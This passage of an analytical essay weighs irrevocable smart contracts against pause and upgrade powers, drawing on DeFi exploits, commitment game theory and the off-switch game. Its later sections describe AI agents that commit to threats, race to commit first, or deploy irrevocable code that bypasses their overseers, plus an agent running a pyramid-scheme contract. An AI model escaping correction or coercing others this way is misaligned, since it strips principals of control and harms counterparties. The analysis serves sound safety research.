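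Losses are also very concentrated, with fewer than 50 of the 601 cases accounting for about 80% of the money lost. Elem and Talmon say the losses follow a power law, in which enormous losses are rare but make up much of the total. They cite a statistical test with p < 0.001 as confirmation, although in the usual version of that test a small p-value is evidence against the fit. Whatever the exact distribution, a pause may go unused for ten years and then save $100 million in an afternoon, so developers can learn little about its value from their own experience. Even the average over 52 cases could change a lot with the next big theft.

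### Balancer with and without a pause

The best comparison would be between two contracts with the same fault, attacked at the same time, where only one could be paused. The Balancer theft of 3 November 2025 comes close, because the time-limited pause described earlier had expired in some of Balancer's older pools but still worked in newer ones.

The fault was a rounding error. *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), by Certora, a security company that works for Balancer, explains that the code rounded an amount down when it should have rounded up, so a trader paid very slightly too little. This normally made no difference, but the attacker found a way to make the error large compared with what was left in the pool, and then profited the same way from many pools. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) counts nine blockchains where this happened.

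According to Elem and Talmon, the attack on Balancer succeeded in fifth-version pools, which could no longer be paused. A monitoring service detected the attack, and the Balancer team paused the sixth-version pools, limiting the loss there. Payment Expert (2025) quotes Balancer's announcement that day: "Any pools that could be paused have been paused."

A pause has an advantage over an upgrade because a team can pause a contract without knowing what is wrong with it. In Certora's timeline, the attacks began at 9:45. Certora noticed them at 10:15 but did not identify the cause until 12:30, and nobody could have written a correct repair in the meantime.

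Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) cites a security firm's same-day estimate of the loss, about $128 million. Balancer's own post-mortem, as Elem and Talmon summarise it, gives $94.8 million stolen and $45.7 million recovered or protected. The $45.7 million shouldn't be read as the value of the pause, because it includes money recovered in other ways.

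One of those ways was to take the money before the thief did. *Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, a proposal by Xeonus and 0xDanko to Balancer's token holders, lists about $3.9 million that outsiders rescued during the attack. Balancer had agreed in advance to pay rescuers who identified themselves 10% of what they returned, up to $1 million per rescue. Some on Arbitrum gave up the reward by staying anonymous. This arrangement needs no key holder, but it relies on a friendly stranger being as quick and skilled as the attacker.

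Balancer and Certora also emptied some older pools that had the weakness but hadn't been attacked yet, saving another $4.1 million. Judging by the block numbers in the proposal, they did this about nine days after the first theft. If the team could still have paused those pools, it could have protected them on the first day. Instead, the deposits stayed exposed to the attacker until the rescue.

The largest recovery, $19.7 million, came from StakeWise, whose emergency group destroyed the thief's tokens and reissued them. The Block's *Balancer plans to distribute $8 million in recovered funds* puts the total recovered at roughly $28 million. Depositors were therefore lucky that StakeWise, a separate organisation from Balancer, had kept the power to revoke its own tokens, because about 70% of the recovered money came back that way.

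Balancer is stronger evidence for the pause than the averages are, because the old and new pools had the same fault and faced the same attacker. It is still not a controlled experiment, since the pools differed in size and age, and the attacker may have gone for the old ones first because nobody could pause them. The theft also doesn't show what depositors had gained from the expiry of Balancer's power to pause. The expiry made the old pools safer from Balancer itself, and some people may have deposited money for that reason.

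### Compound's week of waiting

Compound, whose deposits a16z cited as a sign that people trust code, could stop a mistake only by a vote. At the end of September 2021, its token holders approved an upgrade that contained an error, and the contract began giving some users far too many of Compound's own COMP tokens. Nobody had a key that could stop the payout, and any change had to go through a process that took about a week. The contract held roughly 280,000 tokens at the time, worth about $80 million. Before the repair took effect, somebody triggered a routine transfer that added about 200,000 more.

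This case counts against a slow power to intervene, but it doesn't clearly favour a fast one over none. The faulty payout began with an upgrade. If nobody had been able to change the old rules, they would have kept paying the right amounts. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that the probability of an incident is the same under every arrangement. In practice, the power to upgrade probably makes some mistakes more likely while making it possible to repair others.

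In April 2026, Compound's pause was in place at most 13 minutes after KPK received the alert. The two responses involved different powers. A pause on lending markets does not help when the fault is in a payout it does not cover, so a developer has to guess in advance which functions might fail.

Somebody also has to be there to respond. Nobody could pause the code of Aztec Connect, an Ethereum privacy service that its developers had abandoned, when it ran into trouble in June 2026. Contracts often outlast the companies behind them. The Block's *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit* (2026) reports that the company behind Balancer is winding down while the application continues. If a pause depended on the company's staff, someone else would have to take over the power to use it, or it would become useless.

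### Asking everyone to leave

Developers with no power over a contract can still ask its users to move to a better one. Liquity, which runs a lending application on Ethereum, did this in 2025 with the second version of its code, which was immutable and gave the team no administrative role. Borrowers deposit ether or similar assets and receive a stablecoin called BOLD. Other users can earn a return by putting BOLD into a "stability pool," which helps absorb bad loans.

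Liquity's *V2 Redeployment Updates* (2025) records what happened day by day:

- On 12 February, the team announced that it had learned of a possible problem in the stability pools and advised depositors to withdraw.
- On 13 February, it confirmed the problem and said that, to its knowledge, nobody had lost money.
- By 21 February, it had developed a repair. It told borrowers to close their loans as well and holders of BOLD to sell, and planned a relaunch for mid-March.
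- On 13 March, it postponed the relaunch to hold a public contest in which researchers would look for further faults.
- On 19 May, after more than 800 researchers had taken part and auditors had checked the code again, it launched a new immutable version.

The replacement took 96 days from the first warning. An upgrade could have been much quicker, though a careful team would have tested that too. Every user had to act, and those who did not read the announcements stayed in a contract with a known fault.

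The warning was risky because it showed attackers which part of the code to examine when nobody could stop them from using what they found. A team with the power to pause the code could have done that first and explained why later. Liquity's approach worked because depositors could leave and because someone reported the fault before anyone exploited it, a warning Balancer did not get.

Money is harder to move out of a faulty escrow than out of a lending pool. A lender can withdraw from a pool, but a buyer who could withdraw from an escrow at any time would not have promised much. Suppose somebody finds a fault in the contract after the dataset supplier has begun work. The buyer's 60 is locked until delivery, and moving it requires a way out that both sides agree to. The supplier may reasonably suspect that the reported fault is an excuse to get the money out, and the buyer could demand a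 lower price in the new contract. Moving is therefore hardest for the contracts that make the strongest promises, unless their developers included a way for both parties to cancel together.

ChainSecurity's *Mento MentoLiquityV2 Audit* notes that Mento, a currency project that reused Liquity's code, made its copy of the stability pool upgradable and let its governance change settings that can't be changed in Liquity's version. Liquity had found its fault in the same component. Mento's users get quicker repairs, but they have to trust whoever controls the upgrades.

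### Whether better checking is enough

A power to intervene would be of little use if developers could find every fault before launch. Liquity made roughly this argument for its contest, saying that security had to come first in an immutable deployment. But Liquity had not been careless with the first launch. ChainSecurity's *Liquity Bold Audit* found that the core contracts provided "a good level of security" and rated the system's trustworthiness as high because it was designed to be immutable. The audit also warned that the very complex contracts carried more risk than simpler code, and that audits have limited time and cannot find everything.

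Mathematical proof does not remove the problem. Certora reviewed Balancer's pools in 2022 and proved that users' shares never added up to more than the recorded total and that nobody could create new shares without adding assets. Neither proof rules out a trader paying slightly too little on each exchange.

With hindsight, Certora names two properties that would have exposed the error: a trader who exchanges one token for another and back should never end up with more than they started with, and no user's action should reduce the value of a share. Both are simple, and it is surprising that nobody proved them in 2022. But a proof covers only the properties someone thinks to state, and the next fault may violate a different one.

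Noticing a weakness may not be enough either. Trail of Bits, which had also worked for Balancer, says it had reported the same kind of weakness earlier, but its impact was hard to judge. A developer who can upgrade may leave a doubtful line of code until somebody shows that it is dangerous, but a developer of irrevocable code has to settle every such doubt before launch.

AI systems can now find some of these faults by themselves, which makes the search easier for both developers and attackers. The two effects don't cancel out, because attackers can use newer tools than the developer had at launch. If a developer checks irrevocable code with the tools of 2026 and launches it that year, attackers can still examine it with the tools of 2030, when the developer can do nothing about what they find. Better checking before launch comes too late for contracts already running without an upgrade function,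 so better tools help only the attackers of those contracts.

New contracts benefit from better tools for finding faults, but perhaps not enough to offset the help those tools give attackers. Suppose 10% of contracts contain a serious fault when first written. If checks find 70% of the faults, 3% of contracts are deployed with one. If attackers discover a fifth of those, 0.6% of contracts lose money. Now suppose better tools let checks find 90% of the faults but let attackers discover all the rest. Then 1% of contracts are deployed with a fault, and all of them lose money. Checks would have to find 94% of the faults to keep the share that loses money at 0.6%.

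Cheaper searches also make small contracts worth attacking. If examining a contract costs $10,000 and one in a hundred turns out to be vulnerable, an attacker needs to take $1 million from each vulnerable contract to break even. If the cost falls to $100, then $10,000 is enough. Small escrows have had some protection because they weren't worth an attacker's time, and they may lose it.

The value of being able to stop a contract probably depends on how complicated the contract is. A developer may be able to check every case in a short program that pays 60 when a file arrives, especially if thousands of people use the same code. A lending service that interacts with dozens of other contracts is unlikely to be checked that thoroughly soon, whatever tools its developers have. This favours irrevocable code for simple payments and a power to intervene for large, complicated pools, which fits the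 worked example above.

Developers can also keep checking after launch. Elem and Talmon describe the Credible Layer, a system in which an application lists states that should never occur, such as a healthy loan becoming subject to a forced sale within one transaction. The computer that orders the chain's transactions tests each one against the list and drops any that would break a rule. The blockchain Linea adopted the system in January 2026. Because the system could act before any money moved, response time would hardly matter. Elem and Talmon say its design rules out false alarms, but that is true only if the list is right. Balancer's developers, for example, would have had to think of the back-and-forth rule first. Whoever orders the transactions also gains the power to block them, so a contract behind such a system is no longer fully irrevocable.

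### When somebody steals or buys the power

The formula includes what people lose because they dislike a power to intervene, but it has no separate term for what happens if the wrong person gets that power. In October 2024, attackers compromised the devices on which the developers of Radiant Capital, a lending application, kept their signing keys, and used the power those keys gave them to take about $50 million. The attack began at 15:46. By 17:40, Radiant's council had used a different power to limit the loss, pausing the application on three chains.

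Votes are open to a different kind of attack, because anyone can buy voting tokens. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that an attacker spent $20,200 in September 2026 on tokens of Neutron, a blockchain in maintenance mode. The tokens were enough to pass a vote that gave the attacker control of two applications holding $9.5 million. The attacker moved $1.8 million to Ethereum before validators paused Neutron and then paused the connected Cosmos Hub for about 24 hours.

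A token vote offers little protection once a controlling share of the tokens costs less than the deposits in the contracts are worth. This is most likely when a project is fading, since the token price can collapse while forgotten deposits remain. Abandoned code that nobody can change can't be taken over this way, although an ordinary bug can still drain its deposits.

How much this risk matters depends on what a thief could do with the stolen key. In the worked example, the key holders' power to pause the contract saved $1.68 million a year. If the key could also upgrade the contract, a thief could use it to take the whole $100 million. A 1% yearly chance of that would cost $1 million a year on average, reducing the benefit to $680,000. If the chance were above 1.68%, the key would cost more than it saved. If the key could only pause the contract, a thief could cause about $1 million of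 disruption, or perhaps demand a ransom for lifting the pause. The same 1% chance would then cost around $10,000 a year.

This is a good reason to separate the two powers, but a contract that can be paused and not upgraded still needs a way for people to get their money out after a pause. Balancer's paused pools went into a "recovery mode," in which depositors can withdraw their share. That works for a pool because each depositor's share is already known. An escrow contract has to send the money to either the buyer or the supplier, and if a pause leads to a refund, anyone who can pause the contract after delivery can give the buyer the dataset for free.

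## Binding code also makes threats credible

Code can also do harm when it runs exactly as its developer intended. Suppose the supplier has finished the dataset and no contract fixes the price. The supplier would like 95 but would take 60 rather than waste the file, so the buyer can ignore a demand for 95. The supplier then locks 100 in an irrevocable contract that burns the money if the dataset ever sells for less than 95. A sale at 60 would now leave the supplier 40 worse off than no sale. The buyer believes the threat and pays 95, since the dataset is worth 100 to the buyer.

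This is the bet from Schelling's house example, without a third party who might agree to cancel it. The buyer believes the threat because whoever made it can no longer back down, which is also why a supplier would believe a promise to pay. A blockchain's rules don't distinguish threats from promises, so a developer who makes promises more believable does the same for threats. In the research agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) warn that some of the abilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to those that let them coerce each other. The fifth premise therefore has to include losses from threats as well as from bugs.

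### Commitments that depend on other commitments

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) treats a game as a tree whose branches are the players' possible moves. A player who deploys a contract cuts off some of their own branches, as the supplier did with every price below 95. The players deploy their contracts in a fixed order, and the first contract sets out a response to every contract the second player might choose. Going first is never a disadvantage in this model, because a player with nothing to gain can deploy an empty contract.

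Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, call this kind of move an absolute commitment, meaning an irrevocable strategy, visible to others, that can depend on what the others have committed to. To make its strategy depend on the second player's commitment, the first player can demand that the second deploy one particular program, then check whether the deployed program matches it exactly. This avoids having to work out what any other program will do, which is impossible in general.

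Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate the idea with the letters of last resort. Each new British prime minister writes secret letters to submarine commanders with orders to follow if a nuclear strike destroys the government. The possibility that the prime minister has ordered retaliation may deter an attack, even though retaliation would come too late to save anyone at home. Suppose the enemy can read the letters and has already ordered its submarines to strike if the prime minister orders retaliation. Ordering retaliation would then bring on the attack, while forbidding it would leave the country without a deterrent.

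The result changes if Britain commits first. It could announce that it will order no retaliation if its enemies do the same, and that it will attack immediately if they refuse. The enemies would comply, and all the submarines could go home. This outcome is better, but it depends on a threat to start a nuclear war.

### An escrow that a seller can turn against the buyer

A game is Stackelberg resilient if adding absolute commitments, in any order, doesn't change the players' equilibrium payoffs. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market leader that commits to a strategy before its rival. Landis and Schwartzbach examined two escrow designs with the same purpose and found that only one was resilient.

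The first, by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, is for digital goods. With a price of 60 for the dataset and deposits of 10, a slightly simplified version works as follows:

1. The supplier publishes a fingerprint of the file and deposits 10.
2. The buyer pays in 70, which is the price plus a deposit of 10.
3. The supplier submits either the right file or a wrong one.
4. The buyer accepts the file or disputes it. If the buyer accepts, the supplier gets 70 and the buyer gets 10 back.
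5. If the buyer disputes the file, the contract compares it with the fingerprint. If they match, the supplier gets 70 and the buyer loses the deposit. If they differ, the buyer gets 70 back and the supplier loses the deposit.

Without further commitments, the supplier sends the right file and the buyer accepts it, gaining 40. But suppose the supplier first deploys another program, which will submit the right file only if the buyer has deployed a program that will dispute that file, and will otherwise submit a wrong one. A buyer who refuses gets a wrong file and a refund, and gains nothing. The buyer therefore complies, because getting the right file, falsely disputing it and losing the deposit still leaves a gain of 30.

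The supplier gains nothing from this because it receives the price either way. The proof assumes that players are "weakly malicious," meaning they will hurt others when it costs them nothing. It also assumes that the buyer's gain from the deal exceeds the deposit. With a deposit of 50, the buyer would lose 10 by complying and would rather have no deal. But Landis and Schwartzbach note that in the original design, where players can also submit garbage instead of a file, the attack works with a deposit of any size.

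The attack also fails if only one side can make absolute commitments. The supplier has to submit a file before the buyer decides whether to dispute it, so the supplier's program has nothing to react to unless the buyer can commit beforehand. A buyer who can't deploy such a program is safer than one who can, which is another example of Schelling's point that weakness can be a strength.

Schwartzbach, one of the authors assessing the second escrow, also designed it. The buyer pays the price into the escrow, and the supplier sends the goods outside the blockchain. To dispute the delivery, the buyer adds a deposit, and the supplier can then give up or add one too. If the supplier adds a deposit, an oracle decides who is honest. The winner receives the price and their own deposit, and the loser forfeits theirs.

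Suppose the deposits are 60 and the oracle is wrong 10% of the time. A supplier who forces a false dispute receives 60 if the oracle is right and loses 60 if it is wrong, for an average of 48. Without the dispute, the supplier would receive 60, so it has no reason to force one. The possibility of error therefore protects the buyer. In the first escrow, the fingerprint check never makes mistakes, so a malicious supplier can force a dispute without risk.

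This "resilient" guarantee covers only the moves in the model. If the supplier could also demand a private payment of 30 and commit to sending nothing without it, the buyer would be better off paying under either escrow, because paying leaves a gain of 10 and refusing brings only a refund.

### What a designer can check

Developers have no known fast way to test every contract for such attacks before launch. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that deciding whether a game is Stackelberg resilient is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even given a very long time. Most computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists for such problems.

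The number of possible commitments gives an idea of the difficulty. If a player makes ten decisions with two options each, a contract can leave each decision open or remove either option, so there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible contracts. A rival who goes first can choose a separate response to each one. Hidden moves make the problem worse. With three players, it is then already hard when only one can commit.

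Some games are much easier to check. A computer can quickly check a game with two players who can both see every move. The designer also needs to check only the case where every player can commit, because Landis and Schwartzbach prove that a game that is resilient in that case stays resilient when fewer players can. This is another reason, besides the risk of bugs, to prefer small two-party escrows to applications that let any number of strangers interact. An attacker faces the same difficult search but needs to find only one commitment that works, while the designer has to rule out all of them.

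### Fair and unfair deals from the same device

Conditional commitments can also produce cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player), each player could deploy a program that cooperates if the other has deployed the same program and defects otherwise. If both deploy it, both get 2. Neither has a reason to switch, because the other's program would then defect and the player who switched would get at most 1.

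But the programs could follow an unfair plan. Suppose they specify that Bob always cooperates while Alice cooperates only 60% of the time, and that each defects if the other deploys anything else. Alice averages 2.4 and Bob 1.2. Bob accepts because he would get only 1 by refusing. The programs could also lock in a plan under which both players cooperate 10% of the time and defect otherwise. Each would average 1.1, far less than if both always cooperated, but neither could do better by switching programs alone.

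These are examples of the commitment folk theorem, which Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved for two-player games in 2010. Suitable conditional commitments can support any feasible result that gives each player at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent, which is 1 in this game. Sun and colleagues mention the same idea in a footnote to their case for blockchain commitments.

*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) emphasises the good results in this range. It finds that smart contracts can support efficient outcomes that would not be equilibria without them, and suggests investment problems as a natural use, because the parties can put deposits in escrow. The dataset deal is such a problem. The theorem also implies that good results are possible, but it gives no reason to expect the fair result rather than Alice's. Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete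 to commit first, since whoever does can take nearly all the gains. They cite research in which one agent learned to propose contracts that did this, and they suggest that an agent might disrupt communications to prevent a mediator from seeing its rivals' commitments.

### When two commitments clash

Suppose two agents have a joint project that will earn 6, and each can deploy irrevocable code to demand 5. If the other agent does not give in, the code wrecks the project and each agent loses 10. The agents choose at the same time, and the table lists the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

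| | Second agent can back down | Second agent commits |
|---|---|---|
| First agent can back down | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| First agent commits | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

If only one agent commits, the split is unfair but nothing is wasted. But if neither knows who will give in, the natural equilibrium is for both to commit with the same probability, p. An agent who commits averages 5(1 − p) − 10p, or 5 − 15p. One who doesn't averages 3(1 − p) + p, or 3 − 2p. The two are equal when p is 2/13, about 15%. The chance that both commit is then about 2.4%, and each agent averages about 2.69.

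The average is lower than 3 only because of the clashes, and each agent would have been better off if neither could commit. The average loss of 0.31 comes from rare disasters, so two agents who had dealt peacefully twenty times could easily conclude that there was no danger.

Suppose a neutral party can cancel clashing contracts and restore the payoff of 3 each. An agent that commits gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 3 instead of 1 if the other commits, so both always commit. Their contracts clash every time, the neutral party cancels them, and each agent gets 3. The power to intervene makes both agents better off without either giving up its commitment device.

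The result depends heavily on how reliable the neutral party is, because the agents take more risks when they expect a rescue:

| Neutral party | Chance that each agent commits | Chance of an unresolved clash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 2.4% | 2.69 |
| Never fails | 100% | 0% | 3.00 |
| Fails 1% of the time | 100% | 1% | 2.87 |
| Fails 10% of the time | 100% | 10% | 1.70 |
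| Fails half the time | 31% | 4.7% | 2.38 |

With these payoffs, a neutral party makes the agents better off only if it fails less than about 2.4% of the time. A council that is asleep, divided or too slow one time in ten would do more harm than good. Most of the real interventions described earlier were much less reliable than that, though they dealt with thefts, and an open clash between two known contracts should be easier to recognise.

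### The race to commit first

If one agent could commit first and make sure the other knew, neither would have to guess, and the one that committed first would get 5. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this advantage could push AI systems to commit before they have thought carefully. His argument concerns agents that choose only by the consequences they expect. Such agents will make a threat if they expect the victim to give in, and will give in to threats they believe. As a group they would do better to learn more before committing, but each can gain by committing sooner.

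An agent that predicts a rival's commitment and adjusts to it has in effect moved second, even if the rival has not deployed anything yet. An agent might therefore want to commit before it learns much about the others, but that is when it is most likely to make a bad commitment.

Even agents that only want fairness can clash. *The Commitment Races problem* gives an example in which two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies but define a fair deal differently. Suppose Alice and Bob can each gain up to 10 from a deal, but every unit Alice gains beyond 5 reduces Bob's gain by 2. One standard definition, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the deal with the highest product of the two gains, so Alice gets 5 and Bob gets 10. Another, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same share of its best possible result, so each gets about 6.7. If Alice commits to the second definition and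 Bob to the first, each sees the other as a bully, and no deal can satisfy both.

People seldom carry out ruinous threats, which is some reason to doubt that AI systems would. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could make a devastating commitment just by changing its own code, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He is not certain that the problem is serious. His argument is also theoretical, and the experiments with AI agents described earlier can't settle it, because those agents were bound only by contracts they had accepted.

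One reply is that a sensible agent would not always give in. In the clash example, suppose an agent refuses an unfair demand slightly more than 2 times in 15, even though it loses 10 each time it refuses. Someone who makes the demand then averages slightly less than 5 × 13/15 − 10 × 2/15, which is 3, and would do better by not committing. If everyone knows about this policy, nobody makes unfair demands and the agent never has to refuse one. But the policy is itself a commitment, and if the other side has already committed without knowing about it, the agent averages about −0.47 instead of the 1 it would get by giving in. The two sides also have to agree on what counts as unfair.

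Another proposal is to make clashes less destructive. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), describes two agents who each decide how much of a pie to demand before seeing the other's decision. If both demand 49%, there is no conflict. If both demand 51%, each destroys a little of the other's share in proportion to the shortfall, and both end up with 47%, so a small disagreement causes a small loss. The post also claimed that agents had plenty of time to think, because they could refuse to look at a rival's commitment until they had made their own. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might gain by adding an exception that lets it yield to rivals who committed without knowing about the exception, and stubborn commitments would then be advantageous again.

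Reducing the losses from a clash can also make clashes more frequent. If a clash in the earlier example left each agent with 0 instead of −10, each would commit 67% of the time instead of 15%, and the average payoff would fall from 2.69 to about 1.67. The pie proposal depends on both sides making moderate demands.

A safe Pareto improvement is meant to avoid this problem. It is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. For example, the agents might agree to replace the loss of 10 with 0 but otherwise bargain exactly as before. If each still committed 15% of the time, the average would rise to about 2.93. But it is hard to ensure that they do bargain as before. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the group held a workshop in February on how AI companies could make such improvements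 more likely, and published a research agenda in April.

A blockchain offers a simpler remedy for some clashes, because it puts transactions in a definite order. Each agent could deploy a contract that cancels itself if the other's contract came first. Both could then commit without risk of wrecking the project. But the agents would still race, since the first gets 5 and the second gets 1, and whoever orders the transactions could sell first place. Both agents would also have to choose this kind of contract over one that never cancels.

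### Contracts against outsiders

Two parties can also use a commitment against a third party who has not agreed to it. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) describe in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* how bidders could do this to an auctioneer. Suppose three bidders value an item at 50, 60 and 70, two identical items are for sale, and winners pay what they bid. Normally the two bidders who value the item most each pay just over 50, and the auctioneer collects about 100.

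The keenest bidder now deploys a contract that bids two cents if both other bidders commit to bidding one cent, and just over 50 otherwise. If they comply, the keenest bidder gets one item and the other two have an equal chance of getting the second.

| Bidder's valuation | Gain in the normal auction | Average gain under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | About 25 |
| 60 | About 10 | About 30 |
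| 70 | About 20 | About 70 |

All three prefer the contract, and the auctioneer gets three cents. The bidders do not need to negotiate, since each can read the contract and see that complying is in its interest. The attack fails if some bidders value the items far more than the others do, because they would rather pay than risk losing the draw. In a larger auction, the attacker can win over a few such bidders by promising each a free item.

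Blockchains use similar auctions to decide which transactions go into the next block, so validators could lose most of what they earn from bids. Landis and Schwartzbach show that the attack also works in theory on Ethereum's version, where users pay a fee that the network burns and can add a tip for the validator. They assume that bidders have a good idea of each other's valuations and that the network is not too congested.

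Customers can be victims too. In *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024), Landis and Schwartzbach compare validators who process trades on an exchange to popsicle vendors along a boardwalk. A customer values a popsicle at 10 at the first stall, but only 9 after walking to the second. Competition normally limits the first vendor to a price of 1, because the second would undercut anything higher.

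The first vendor can escape this limit with a contract that gives its popsicles away if any other vendor commits to charging less than 10. A vendor that did so would sell nothing against a free popsicle, so the others lose nothing by charging 10. The customer then faces the same price everywhere, and the first vendor can take the full 10. The others gain nothing by complying, so the first vendor could offer them a small bribe. Landis and Schwartzbach wrote in 2024 that this attack was not yet feasible, partly because most blockchains allow contracts only a limited set of instructions. They published it as a warning about what more capable blockchains might make possible.

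Cartels often fall apart because each member can gain by cheating and no court will enforce an agreement to fix prices. Irrevocable code could enforce it. The members would all want the contract to keep running, so a rule that let them cancel it by mutual consent would not help customers. Only someone outside the cartel with the power to intervene could stop it.

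## Correcting an AI agent that has bound itself

When an AI agent makes a deal, its own principal is the party most likely to want to stop it. Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to buy the dataset, and the agent promises the supplier 60 on delivery. If the company can shut the agent down or change its instructions before it pays, the supplier has to judge the company rather than the agent. Even if the agent has kept every promise it ever made, the supplier will refuse the job if it expects the company to overrule the agent after delivery.

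The agent could instead lock the 60 in irrevocable code, which the supplier can rely on. If the company then discovers that the agent misread its instructions and ordered the wrong dataset, it can shut the agent down and cut off its access to company funds. But the code runs without the agent and will still pay the supplier when the file arrives.

To correct an agent, the principal must be able to change what happens after learning something new. Commitment requires giving up that ability, at least for the reasons the counterparty fears. These requirements conflict only when they apply to the same act at the same time. The company can control everything the agent buys next week without controlling this payment. But the supplier cannot count on the payment if the company can cancel it for any reason after delivery.

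In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) recommend commitment devices, which enforce agreements between agents, for failures of cooperation. For misuse and misalignment (an AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that people did not intend), they recommend oversight layers, which let a user or somebody else intervene in what an agent does, and rollbacks, which undo it afterwards. But a single purchase can involve both kinds of problem. The supplier may fear hold-up while the company fears that its agent has made a mistake, and a rollback that protects the company would take away the supplier's assurance that the agreement will be kept.

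### What an off switch is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to study the value of correction. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. U may be negative, and the robot is unsure of its value. The robot wants whatever is best for the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once stands for any way of bypassing the human, such as disabling the switch. Deploying irrevocable code would be another.

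An ideal overseer stops every harmful action and no others. Without a switch, the robot has to choose between acting and doing nothing before it knows whether the action is harmful. An ideal overseer's power to stop the robot is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over everything that might happen. This value is never negative, for the same reason that free information never hurts somebody who uses it sensibly. It is zero if the robot already knows whether the action would help or harm.

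Suppose a purchase has a 90% chance of gaining the company 10 and a 10% chance of costing it 60. Without a switch, the average gain is 9 − 6 = 3. A perfect switch prevents the losses and raises the average to 9, so it is worth 6. The table also includes some overseers who make mistakes.

| Overseer | Bad purchases missed | Good purchases stopped | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 3.0 |
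| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 9.0 |
| Fairly careful | 50% | 20% | 4.2 |
| Too cautious | 50% | 40% | 2.4 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |

Stopping good purchases is expensive here because most purchases are good. If an overseer misses half of the bad purchases, the company benefits from the switch only if the overseer stops fewer than a third of the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

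They also work out the value of a fallible overseer when the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows the action, π′(U) the rate at which that probability rises with U, and C the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next-best choice, is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

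The first term is the benefit of having an overseer who is more likely to allow an action when it is more valuable. The second is the loss that the overseer's interruptions would cause if they happened at random. The switch is therefore most useful when the robot is very unsure and the overseer is good at telling valuable actions from harmful ones.

Their main example of a fallible human is optimistic, because it assumes people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the purchasing example, one version of their formula gives an overseer who wrongly stops 27% of the good purchases but misses only about 1 in 400 of the bad ones, for an average result of about 6.6. But a disastrous contract may look like a bargain, and then a larger loss is no easier to notice. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's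 best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

The game also explains why an agent might avoid correction even when it means well. Suppose the purchasing agent overlooks the 10% risk and is certain that the purchase will bring in 10. If it waits for the fairly careful overseer, who stops 20% of good purchases, it expects only 8 on average. It therefore bypasses the overseer, although the company would actually average 4.2 with the overseer and 3 without. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain about U has a reason to bypass any human who sometimes makes mistakes.

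An overconfident agent thus has a motive, unrelated to reassuring a supplier, to deploy irrevocable code. The contract could look the same in either case, so the company may struggle to tell a sensible promise from an attempt to escape correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest building agents that are unsure what people want, which gives them a reason to accept correction. But an agent that underrates its own knowledge becomes less useful, and one that can learn what people want in other ways may prefer to disable the off switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

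### The missing counterparty

The game has only a human and a robot, so it leaves out third parties whom the switch might deter. Suppose that some suppliers refuse to deal with an agent whose principal can stop a payment. Even a perfect switch, which raises the average result from 3 to 9, is then worth having only if more than a third of suppliers still accept. With the fairly careful overseer, the average is 4.2, so more than 71% would have to accept.

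A bigger problem is that the supplier fears the kind of overseer this game treats as ideal. A rational human in the model stops any action worth less than 0. Before the deal, the purchase is worth 40 to the company, since it gets a dataset worth 100 for 60. But once the file has arrived, the only remaining action is the payment, which is worth −60. Unless it cares about future business, a company that behaves like the ideal overseer would always stop the payment. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described.

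A switch that works only until the agent deploys the contract avoids this problem, since the supplier has not spent anything yet, but it prevents fewer mistakes. If half of the bad purchases are discovered before the agent commits and half afterwards, a perfect overseer with the early switch averages 9 − 3 = 6, compared with 9 for a switch that works at any time. The early switch gives half the benefit of full control without weakening the promise. The switch that works at any time is better for the company only if more than two thirds of suppliers would accept it.

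### Contracts that outlast the agent

The company in these examples knows which agent it has to stop. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, are more worried about cases where nobody does. In their main example, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency however it likes, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme run by a smart contract. They describe three ways in which the blockchain makes this worse:

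- *Autonomy*: there may be no bank or other institution that can stop the agent's payments or reverse them. The contract may go on attracting victims after somebody has shut the agent down.
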